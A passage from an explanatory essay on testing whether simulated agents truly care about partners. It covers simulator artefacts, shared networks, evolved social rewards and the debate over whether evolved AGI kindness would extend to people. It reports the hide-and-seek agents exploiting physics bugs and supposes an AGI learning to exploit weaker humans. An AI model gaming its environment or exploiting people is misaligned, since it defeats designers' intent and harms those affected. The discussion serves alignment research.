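Renaming the game and its options and telling a new story makes the game harder to recognise. The model could still recognise the pattern of payoffs, so the designer should also change the numbers. A more direct test keeps the familiar name but reverses the effects, so that "cooperate" takes points from the partner and "defect" gives it points. A model repeating what it has read will tend to choose "cooperate", while one trying to benefit its partner should choose "defect", even if it loses some points itself. The peg with opposite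 effects served as the same control in the chimpanzee experiment.

The model also has to understand the altered game. The designer can check this by asking the model, before it chooses, what each option would give its partner, and analysing runs with wrong answers separately. The question may itself draw the model's attention to its partner, so the designer should ask it in only half of the runs and compare the choices made with and without it.

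## Simulator artifacts that resemble cooperation

Agents can also look social because of how someone wrote the simulation. For instance, the program may give them no way to refuse help, or it may credit one agent's meals to another.

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes errors from artefacts. An error is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does, such as a loop that skips some of the agents. An artefact is an important result that depends on a detail the developer thought was irrelevant, and it can occur in a program that works exactly as intended. If cooperation appears on a board of square tiles but not hexagonal ones, the shape of the tiles is helping to produce it.

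A selfish baseline reveals some of these faults, because agents without a social drive will also seem to cooperate in a faulty world. But a fault can also hide a working drive. If the program makes every agent share its food, agents with and without the drive will share equally often.

### Players that all update at once

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation in which cooperation survived among players with no memory. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of a 2024 textbook by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, describes the rules. Each square of a grid holds one player, which either cooperates or defects. In every round it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets T points from a cooperator, and every other result is worth 0. All players then simultaneously copy the strategy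 of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, which includes themselves. With T = 1.85, the share of cooperators settles at around 31.8 per cent from most starting positions.

Cooperators survive by forming clusters. On a long straight border between the two strategies, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it scores 6. A defector across the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.85, or 5.55. The front row of defectors therefore switches to cooperation. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.25, more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators. Defectors lose ground along straight borders and gain it at corners, and neither strategy takes over.

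Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that few natural societies have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the centre. When all players updated together, the same intricate pattern appeared. When at most one player updated at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

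The scores on the straight border partly explain the difference. If one defector switches to cooperation before the rest of its row, the defectors on either side of it then have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.4. The new cooperator's best cooperating neighbour scores only 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next turn. Cooperators can no longer advance along the border as a row, but defectors can still expand at corners. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) likewise notes that random updating disturbs straight borders and that irregular borders favour defectors.

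Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation can survive over a range of payoffs even when players don't all update at once. Nowak's later chapter gives an example with T = 1.59, in which a block of nine cooperators spreads through a world of defectors although only one random player updates at a time. Players in this version don't play themselves, which changes the thresholds. With simultaneous updating, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing when T is below 1.6, so the example comes from a range that already favours cooperators.

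*Robustness and fragility*, the next chapter of the textbook, tests how much the original result depends on such details. It changes the model in one respect at a time, on an 81 × 81 grid with T = 1.85:

| Change to the model | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| Players choose at random in 4% of updates | About 15% |
| Players choose at random in 5% of updates | About 3% |
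| Players do not play themselves | None, apart from a few initial clusters |
| Players update one after another | None |
| Two defectors get 0.1 points each instead of 0 | None, apart from a few initial clusters |

Having players also play against themselves is a simplification that favours cooperation, because it gives every cooperator an extra point and every defector nothing. With T = 1.3, however, more than half of the players cooperated in the long run even with random choices in 5 per cent of updates and the other three changes all made at once. Huberman and Glance had therefore found a real artefact at one payoff, which is not a general reason to dismiss cooperation on grids.

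Updating one player at a time is not necessarily more realistic. Nowak notes that simultaneous updating suits species whose generations do not overlap. Huberman and Glance found that when players updated separately but used out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation. In other games the order hardly matters. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* reports very similar results for both kinds of updating.

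A related problem can arise in a gridworld when two learning agents reach for the same food in the same time step. If the program always moves agent A first, A gets the food every time. Agent B wastes its effort and eventually learns to stay away whenever A is close. B has only learned that it can't win, but an observer would see it as politely letting A eat. If the program shuffles the order at every step, B gets about half of the contested meals and has a reason to try.

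### Agents that cannot refuse

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated agents that help others who resemble them. Each of 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that works like a visible marking, and a tolerance, which is zero or more. In each generation, every agent meets three others at random. An agent gives to another if their tags differ by no more than the giver's tolerance. Giving lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1.

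To produce the next generation, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the higher score. Each copy has a 10 per cent chance of getting a new random tag and a separate 10 per cent chance of a small change in tolerance. The program resets any tolerance below zero to zero. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6 per cent of meetings. They remembered nothing about each other, and an agent that donated was no more likely to receive a donation.

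Most of this giving happened within large clusters of agents with nearly identical tags. Occasionally an agent appeared whose tag was close enough to the cluster's to receive gifts but whose tolerance was too low to give many back. Its descendants multiplied and formed a new cluster. Because they had inherited the same tag, they gave to each other, and the overall giving rate recovered.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, pointed out that agents with identical tags had no choice but to give, because the difference between their tags was 0 and tolerance was never below 0. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97 per cent of its members had exactly the same tag. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall to one millionth below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone, and changed nothing else, giving dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent.

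Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result but disagreed about what it meant. In their reply, they argued that the new version produced too many agents that never gave. For an agent with zero tolerance, half the changes in tolerance lead to refusal, so about 5 per cent of its copies would refuse everyone. When Riolo and colleagues made such changes less common, or added a separate gene for never giving, cooperation could still emerge. How much emerged depended on the number of meetings, how much a giver lost by giving, and other settings. The reply includes no rates. They also argued that agents that refuse can take over one cluster while a more generous cluster grows to replace it.

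Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the original model twice and found that giving depended on a rule that let agents give when the difference in tags exactly equalled their tolerance. When they required the difference to be strictly less than the tolerance, agents with zero tolerance gave to nobody, and giving fell to 0.0 per cent in every setting they tried. They also found that agents almost never gave to anyone whose tag differed from their own. With three meetings per generation, adding a tiny amount of noise whenever the program copied a tag reduced giving from about 74 per cent to between 1.5 and 5.1 per cent, depending on how the program treated equal scores. With this noise and up to ten meetings, giving never rose above about 16 per cent.

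Edmonds and Hales conclude that compulsory giving to identical agents can sustain cooperation when groups of clones copy themselves exactly. This is much narrower than the claim that similarity leads to cooperation. Riolo and colleagues' reply suggests that giving can sometimes persist when agents are able to refuse, but no one could have known that from the original model alone.

A gridworld can force agents to share in less obvious ways. Suppose the programmer makes agents drop any food they are carrying when another agent bumps into them, so that the two don't block each other. Hungry agents would learn to bump into agents carrying food, and the food would pass to those that needed it. The carriers would look generous although they never chose to give anything away.

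### Faults in the physics and the scoring

Agents in a simulated physical world often behave in ways the designer did not know were possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects examples from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. To save computing time, one simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Longer steps make the physics less accurate, so evolution can favour a body that benefits from the inaccuracy.

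A similar shortcut could make agents look social. Suppose a simulator uses longer time steps in empty areas and shorter ones where several bodies are close together. If agents lose less energy per second when the time steps are short, they will do better in groups. A selfish agent would then learn to stay near its partner, although neither helps the other.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes the best-known case with learning agents. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a playground with walls, ramps and blocks that agents could move and lock in place. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The agents received no reward for touching the objects.

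*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agents also exploited mistakes in the playground. Early on, the hiders found that they could run away forever. After the researchers fixed this, the seekers eventually learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a move the researchers had not meant the physics to allow.

The endless escape shows how a team score can be misleading. Someone who measured only how long every hider stayed out of sight would have recorded excellent teamwork, although each hider could have run away without help. To credit the hiders with cooperation, a researcher would need evidence that one hider's actions made another harder to find. One test is to replay the episode with one hider standing still. If the others stay hidden for just as long, that hider's original actions made no difference to them.

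Scoring faults can be harder to notice because they don't look strange on the screen. If a program stores two agents' rewards in a list and hands them out in reverse order, each agent earns points when the other eats. Two selfish learners would then feed each other, and their designer might mistake this for friendship. A simple test is to script one agent to eat while the other stands still, and check which one receives the points.

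Rounding errors can also put helpful agents at a disadvantage. Galán and colleagues note that most computers give a result slightly below zero for 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2, because they store these decimals only approximately. Suppose an agent with 0.6 units of energy gives away 0.4 and uses 0.2 to walk home. It should have exactly zero left, but a rule that removes every agent with negative energy would kill it. In an evolving population, this would select against agents that give away all they can spare. Counting energy in whole units avoids the problem.

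An omission in the simulator's energy accounting can have a larger effect. If parents lose no energy when they reproduce but their offspring are edible, a selfish population may learn to gather in one place, mate constantly and eat the young. Statistics on time spent together and number of births would make this look like a close-knit society. The designer can detect the fault by adding up all the energy in the simulated world at every step, since the total should rise only when new food appears.

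### Partners that share a network

Designers often train several agents with one neural network, so that each agent's experience improves the policy they all follow. The agents may still act differently when they see different things. Yoshida and Man used a shared network in the world where two agents could rescue each other.

Agents can share a network without sharing rewards. Suppose two copies play a single round in which each can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. The network outputs a probability of helping, and each copy makes its own random choice, so what one copy does has no effect on how much it can expect from the other. If each update uses only the reward of the agent that acted, withholding help earns 1 point more on average, so a plain policy-gradient learner will move towards withholding, just as it would with two separate networks.

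The result is different if the designer adjusts the network as a whole, for example by making small random changes to the weights and keeping those that raise one agent's score. Each change affects both copies, so a change that makes the agent help also makes its partner help, and the agent's score rises by 3 − 1 = 2 points. Training will favour helping even though the score contains only one agent's own points. The clones in the tag model benefited in a similar way, since an agent that gave to its own kind usually belonged to a group that gave to it.

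Copies can also keep cooperating because they switch actions at the same time. Suppose they share a table with one estimate for helping and one for withholding. Each copy chooses the action with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent of the time. While both mostly help, helping earns an average of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 points and withholding earns 2.7. The estimate for withholding slowly rises until it passes 1.7, and both copies then switch together.

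Withholding now brings only 0.3 points, because the partner has stopped helping too. The estimate for withholding falls quickly, since the copies withhold in most rounds, while the estimate for helping has hardly changed. Both copies soon go back to helping. If they learn in small steps and start out helping, they help in about 84 per cent of rounds in the long run, although either would always have earned more by withholding. With separate tables, one agent can switch to withholding while the other is still helping, and profit from that help.

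Shared networks can also produce habits that work only between copies. An agent might always leave food on the left side of a door because its copy always looks there. If its partner came from another training run and looked on the right, the food would go to waste. This would show that the smooth exchange in training depended on both agents having learned the same habit. It would not show that the agent had no social drive, because it might still be trying to feed its partner.

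### Agents that gather around food

Time spent close together, which researchers often treat as a sign of attachment, is weak evidence of it on a small board. If a program puts two agents on different random squares of a five-by-five board, they will be within two squares of each other 56 per cent of the time, counting a diagonal step as one. On a 20-by-20 board the figure is about 5 per cent.

Food can bring agents together on a large board too. Suppose two agents each spend 60 per cent of their time on the squares around the only food tile, and neither responds to the other. If their visits are independent, both will be there 36 per cent of the time. An observer who compared this with the 5 per cent expected from random placement would wrongly conclude that the agents were seeking each other out. Walls can have the same effect. Two badly trained agents that keep trying to move up and left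 will both get stuck in the top left corner, where they will seem to be staying together deliberately.

To test whether the partner matters, the designer can remove it and record where the agent goes. If the agent still spends 60 per cent of its time by the food, the food is enough to explain its position. The designer can also record the other agent alone, overlay the two recordings, and count how often the agents would have been close. If the real pair spends clearly more time together than this, the agents have some effect on each other's movements.

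The solo runs should have the same food layout and timing as the run with both agents. If food appears every hundred steps, both agents will go to it at the same moments, and solo runs with different schedules would not show this. The amount of food per agent should also match, because an agent that no longer has to compete for food may spend less time waiting for it.

Even a real difference may not come from attraction. Two agents that cannot pass each other in a corridor may stay close because they are stuck. Replacing the partner with a box that moves along the partner's recorded path would show how much of the closeness comes from blocked movement. The box should take up the same space as the partner but, unlike the decoy described earlier, should not look like a partner.

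### Checks on the simulator

A designer can test for most of these artifacts by changing one part of the program and training new agents, since agents trained before the change may keep their old behavior. To test the update order, the designer can compare a fixed order, an order shuffled at each step, and simultaneous moves. If cooperation appears under only one of these, it depends on the timing, and the designer has to justify that timing or drop the claim.

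Agents also need to be able to refuse to help and keep what they have. Refusing should be as easy to find as helping, since agents that rarely try it may never learn its value. The dispute over the tag model shows that a simulation can also be biased toward refusal, so the designer should vary how often agents try refusing. If helping disappears as soon as agents can refuse, that is stronger evidence of an artifact than if it disappears only when refusals are very common at the start.

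An agent that acts at random gives a baseline for any measure of helping. If one of its five actions hands over food, it will do so in 20 per cent of the steps when it can, with no motive to help. The designer can also pair a trained agent with a partner that moves at random. If the pair's cooperation score hardly changes, the score does not depend on how the partner behaves. A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because even a caring agent may be unable to reach a partner that keeps wandering off.

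The designer can test for the effects of a shared network by training separate networks and then pairing agents from different runs. Each network learns from only one agent's experience, so it may need twice as many episodes to become equally skilled. Without the extra training, a drop in helping could result from less practice.

The most demanding check is to rebuild the simulation, preferably from the written description rather than the old code. Galán and colleagues recommend repeating experiments on other platforms and in other programming languages. When Edmonds and Hales first rebuilt the tag model, agents with three meetings per generation gave 73.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly the published figure, but agents with two meetings gave 42.6 per cent of the time instead of 4.3. If Edmonds and Hales had compared only the three-meeting setting, they would have missed the difference.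 The published description had not explained what the program did when two agents had equal scores, and they matched the original figures only when they let the current agent win every tie. They conclude that nobody should trust a simulation until someone has independently replicated it.

In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) tested Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of social norms. They could get the opposite of his results by running the model for longer, slightly changing some of its parameters, or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. A second version of a model should therefore run well past the point where the first one stopped.

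*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment with a pretrained agent in a different physics environment, where the agent saw only computer-generated first-person views. The agent developed similar tool use and counter-strategies, which suggests that they don't depend on the details of one physics engine. But a pretrained agent may already have known about the famous experiment, so its behaviour is not fully independent evidence. The new version also had only one hider and one seeker, which took turns, so it could not test whether teammates would work together.

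## When payoffs produce a lasting drive or habit

A payoff for helping can create a social drive as well as produce behavior that looks like one. If agents reproduce according to their payoffs, reward functions that make agents help when it brings high payoffs will leave more copies. A single agent that has received enough payoffs for helping might also keep helping after the payoffs stop. A designer who removed every payoff from the start would remove this confound, but also a possible source of the drive.

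### Rewards that evolve because they pay

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the evolutionary part of this idea an exact form. Suppose that a learner may be born into any of a range of worlds. A researcher gives it a candidate reward function r, lets it live in a world chosen at random, and scores the history h of its life with a fitness function F, which stands for reproductive success. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate with the highest average score:

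r* = argmax E[F(h)]

The learner never receives F. It learns only from r, which may look quite different.

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a gridworld of four small rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry, and a meal prevented hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a 10 per cent chance per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step while it was thirsty and −0.01 while it was not, so quenching its thirst was rewarding in itself.

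Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. A much larger penalty made water so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

A partner could replace the water in this example. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by feeding a partner but later avoids 1.5 points of damage from predators, a net gain of 0.5. A selfish learner might need 200 chances to discover this, while a learner with a social drive, here a small reward when the partner eats, might need only 20. The drive would then lead to 180 more helpful acts, worth 90 points to the agent. If both learners discovered the payoff equally quickly, the drive would add nothing and selection would not favour it. A very strong drive would harm the agent by making it help even when it lost 2 points by doing so. Payoffs are therefore most likely to produce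 a social drive when selfish learners tend to miss them, as with the green mushrooms and the dropped key.

In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, an evolved reward shaped agents' behavior before that behavior brought any food. The agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding, so agents learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared. An observer of that first half would find no payoff for opening boxes, because the payoff had influenced which reward function was chosen before the agent's life began.

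### What evolves when the payoff comes from a partner

Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, studied which inner rewards evolve when two learners can reciprocate. In their model, random pairs from a large population play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for life. Each player inherits four inner rewards, one for each combination of its own choice and its partner's, and learns from these instead of from its points. The points determine only how many offspring it leaves.

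A pair can settle into making the same two choices every time only if both players find that outcome rewarding. Dridi and Akçay therefore classify the inner rewards by their signs. These are seven of the types:

| Type | Both help | Only the player helps | Only the partner helps | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |
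| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Avoid Sucker's Payoff | + | − | + | + |
| Matcher | + | − | − | + |
| Pareto | + | − | − | − |

Other-regard is the closest to unconditional kindness because it makes every act of help rewarding. In a competition among the first four types, each of the other three could invade a population of Other-regard players, and Other-regard survived only in mixtures that included Realistic players. Realistic players could also invade a Selfish population by learning to defect against Selfish players while often cooperating with each other.

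Dridi and Akçay then let all four numbers evolve in games of 150 rounds. Agents that found mutual help rewarding and one-sided help punishing did well, and cooperation became more common as b rose relative to c. The population still spent about 15 to 20 per cent of the time with Selfish rewards at every ratio they tried. When they cut the games to ten rounds, Selfish became the most common type at every ratio, because the conditional cooperators no longer had time to learn to stop helping a selfish partner.

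Another set of simulations included a weight more like λ. The inner reward was the player's own points plus three terms whose weights evolved. The first term was proportional to the partner's points, as the λ term is. The second was proportional to the product of the two players' points, after adding a constant to each to keep them positive, and the third depended on the gap between the two players' points. When b was high enough relative to c, the weight on the product rose to about 0.5, but the weight on the partner's points alone stayed negative.

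A positive weight on the product means that a player cares more about its partner's payoff when its own payoff is higher. With c = 1 and the constants Dridi and Akçay used, the product term makes an extra point for the partner worth 1 to a player that has just lost a point, and 3.5 to one that has just gained 4. A cost sweep on such an agent would give different values of λ at different times. The evolved concern did not make mutual help more common. Pairs defected together less often, but more of them ended up with one player helping and the other taking.

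Players in the model add up the rewards from each action instead of averaging them, so a player can come to favour an action because it takes that action often. This makes cooperation easier than it would be for many other learners. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and the partner always helps. A player that learns from its actual points gets 2 for helping and 3 for withholding. If it already helps more than 60 per cent of the time, it collects more in total from helping and will tend towards helping every time. A learner that compared averages would switch to withholding. Because the adding rule can sustain cooperation without any social drive, tests of these evolved rewards need a selfish baseline that learns by the same rule.

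### Evolving rewards for a group

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, evolved social rewards in agents with neural networks. The agents played Clean Up and Harvest, the river-cleaning and apple-picking games from the earlier experiments on reward sharing. Each agent's reward was its own points plus the output of a small reward network. In the most successful version, this network took as input a running total of each player's recent points. Five agents from a population of 50 played each game. They learned by reinforcement during play, while selection copied and slightly altered the more successful networks.

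Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing who played together and which networks to copy:

| Reward network | Choice of players | Score used to select reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | Group total near 0 in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own points | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Grouped by recent cooperation | None | Same as with no network and random players |
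| One per agent | Grouped by recent cooperation | The agent's own points | Very high group totals |
| One shared by all five players | Random | The group's total points | About as high as with grouping and individual networks |

Grouping agents by how much they clean gives helpful agents a payoff, because an agent that cleans more than most next plays with others that clean a lot. Agents without reward networks did not learn to take advantage of this. The payoff changed behaviour only when it could also select the reward that agents learned from.

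The shared network needed no grouping because it was scored on the group's total, which rises whenever an agent gives help for which b exceeds c. Policies still competed on each agent's own points. Selection could therefore favour a reward for helping even though helping did not benefit the agent that did it.

The two games produced different rewards. In Clean Up, the evolved network was close to a simple social drive that made other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, two parts of the network had large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from taking too many apples. Networks that received players' expected future earnings instead of their recent ones generally did worse, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those earnings.

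### Freezing the evolved reward

In a population that both learns and evolves, the same payoff shapes an agent's policy during its life, as it would for any selfish learner, and shapes the reward function over generations. An observer who sees only the evolved population in its usual environment cannot tell which of these two effects makes an agent feed its partner.

To test whether evolution has produced a working social drive, the designer can stop evolution and give the evolved reward function to new agents with untrained policies. These agents then learn on a board where helping brings no payoff, alongside a selfish baseline. If the agents with the evolved reward learn to help and the baseline does not, it has. To check that the payoff was responsible, the designer can evolve a second set of reward functions in a world where helping never brings a payoff. If the payoff was responsible,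 new agents with those rewards should not learn to help.

The policies have to be new because offspring may inherit more than a reward function. In Wang and colleagues' system, copied agents kept the policy weights their predecessors had learned, so an agent could start out able to clean the river. Evolution has to stop during the test because helping now only loses points, so selection would begin to remove the drive. Wang and colleagues report no test of this kind, but they did assign reward networks to policies at random, which makes it less likely that a network worked with only one policy.

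A board with a helpless partner could miss some evolved drives. A Matcher agent, for example, finds help rewarding only when its partner helps too. If the partner can't do anything, helping always brings the Matcher a punishment, and it learns to stop. The designer should add a second board where the partner helps at every step, whatever the agent does, so that helping still brings no payoff. A Matcher will help on the second board only, an Other-regard agent will help on both, and a selfish agent that compares average results will help on neither.

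### Whether paid kindness can outlast the pay

A payoff might also have lasting effects within one life, without changing the reward function. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed this as an alternative to the short-lived spillover of value from self to others. In a very social species whose young can rarely look after themselves, others' well-being often predicts one's own. A child who smiles at someone may be more likely to get food. The child could learn to value other people's well-being without any extra brain circuit, although the commenter conceded that free riders might evolve and undermine this.

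Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. Byrnes was not allowed to drive as a child, but began without hesitation at the legal age. Bedtimes, hobbies, religious practices and political beliefs changed too. A child benefits from having healthy, happy parents, but much of that benefit ends with financial independence, and adolescents often seem not to care about their parents' well-being even before then. Byrnes also did not see why kindness towards parents should spread to everyone, since children who call their parents "mom and dad" do not use those names for everyone they meet.

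The commenter answered that kindness need not become permanent. People keep being kind because they correctly predict that it will bring good results, which it does "across almost all environments". Someone who moves from a religious village to a city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but being nice still works. The commenter also argued that many psychopaths learned antisocial behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness was not rewarded, and that many can behave well in stable surroundings with strong social feedback.

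Here the commenter changes the claim, saying that kindness lasts because the payoff lasts. That gives no reason to expect kindness where the payoff is known to be missing. Byrnes, who holds that every motivation must ultimately rest on innate rewards, asked whether the commenter also believed that adults have an innate drive to be nice. If they do, childhood payoffs aren't needed to explain adult kindness.

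Byrnes had made the broader case in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, which contrasts learning that continues throughout life with learning that gets stuck after childhood. As evidence for continued learning, it notes that the effects of parenting style tend to fade when children grow up, and that whole societies have changed their minds about matters such as gay marriage. People move house, change jobs and fall in love, and so try many patterns of behaviour until they find ones that suit their innate rewards. Byrnes accepts some exceptions, since regional accents last and childhood phobias can. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* also points to feral children and neglected orphans as extreme cases in which early surroundings matter.

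The phobia example suggests when a habit of kindness might outlast its payoff. A habit of giving that depends on getting something back fades when the returns stop, because the agent learns from each gift that giving no longer brings a return.

But suppose that an agent gives away 1 point each time because withholding brings a fine of 2. When the fines end, giving still loses 1 point, which matches the agent's estimate, so the agent can discover the change only by withholding. With a learning rate of 0.1, it must withhold seven times before its estimate for withholding rises above its estimate for giving. If it withholds once in a hundred chances, the habit will last for about 700 chances, or permanently if it never withholds.

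A habit can survive because the alternative never occurs to someone, as with a person who has met only believers and never imagined leaving the faith. Byrnes doubts that adult kindness survives for this reason, because everyone has thought of not doing a nice thing. But a simulated agent may explore much less than a person, so a designer should be more cautious about attributing its help to an innate drive if the environment once punished it for not helping.

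To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to observe people with plenty of experience of a situation where they know kindness brings no return. Kindness should fade there if it is a learned prediction of payoff, but if it rests on an innate drive, it should continue as long as the drive outweighs what people give up to be kind. Evidence from toddlers who help without a material reward cannot settle the matter, because they may already have had months of smiles in return. Testing the commenter's point about psychopathy would also require studying children who grew up with adoptive parents, because abusive parents may pass on genes that affect their children's innate rewards.

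A simulation could test the claim about "almost all environments". The designer trains groups of selfish agents in one, ten or a hundred worlds where helping increases their own reward, then moves them all to an unfamiliar world where it does not and lets them keep learning. If the habit generalises, agents trained in more worlds should help more at first. The number of times they help before stopping measures how long the habit lasts, and agents with a strong enough social drive should never stop.

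### Whether the concern would extend to people

Even a real and lasting social drive may apply only to certain partners. Byrnes argues against trying to get kind AGIs by blindly evolving them in a world where they gain by cooperating. They would probably develop social instincts towards the other AGIs in the simulation, but not necessarily towards people. Byrnes expects evolution to build these instincts on a messy collection of cues that another AGI is present, and thinks nobody could say in advance whether a human would trigger those instincts. The AGIs might treat people as members of their group, as outsiders, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Humans are similarly inconsistent with animals, since they keep pets and also run factory farms.

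Jacob Cannell, who also expects AGI to resemble the brain, disagreed with Byrnes in an online exchange. Cannell asked how evolution would produce a drive that covered simulated people but excluded real ones. The agent would need an oddly specific way to detect the difference, and confidence about how many levels of simulation there were. People readily see minds in animals and even lifeless objects, so Cannell would find it strange if an AGI that grew up among realistic simulated humans failed to recognise real ones.

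This stems from a disagreement about how much of social life is innate. Cannell thinks most of the brain's learning comes from curiosity and from empowerment, the pursuit of influence over what happens next. In this account, once a child has learned a model of other people, trying to influence them leads to status-seeking, without a separate drive for status. Cannell explains revenge as ordinary planning by someone who is angry, and guilt as regret combined with altruism. Byrnes thinks more of these motives have their own innate circuits, because people can pursue revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, and because such feelings match what would have helped someone thrive in a small band of hunter-gatherers.

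Cannell does agree that altruism and empathy depend partly on innate circuitry, that a capable AGI could lack it, and that its designers would have to put it in. Cannell also considers this circuitry more fragile than curiosity, because it has to work with a learned understanding of other minds.

Byrnes and Cannell also have different simulations in mind. Byrnes describes AGIs that evolve among other AGIs of similar power, while Cannell describes an AGI that grows up among realistic humans. Cannell's argument is stronger for the second case, but it mainly shows that the AGI would recognise people as thinking beings. It could do so without caring about them, just as a factory farm worker can recognise that animals think without caring about them.

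The evolved rewards described above suggest that Byrnes's warning is justified for simple simulations. Wang and colleagues' reward networks take each player's earned points as input. A person who joined the game would have no points unless a programmer assigned some, and the network's output would then depend on that choice. If the drive evolved by Hamilton's rule and depends on shared genes, a human would have none of the agents' artificial genes.

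Rewards that evolved through repayment could also fail when one partner is much weaker than the other. Avoid Sucker's Payoff, for example, rewards both mutual help and taking from a helpful partner. Among equals, exploitation is hard to sustain because a partner that keeps losing will learn to stop helping. A much weaker partner may have no way to stop, so an AGI with this reward could learn to exploit people even if it recognised them perfectly well.

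A designer can look for these limits by evolving agents among one kind of partner and then introducing another. The newcomer should have the same needs but a different body, and the agents should first have a chance to learn what its hunger looks like. The designer can then increase what the agents must give up to help until they stop, which will show how much of their concern extends to the newcomer. The test can be repeated with a newcomer too weak to return their help or resist them. If the agents' concern extends to a strong newcomer but not to a weak one, the drive depends on the partner's power. Changing only the partner's appearance would not have revealed this.
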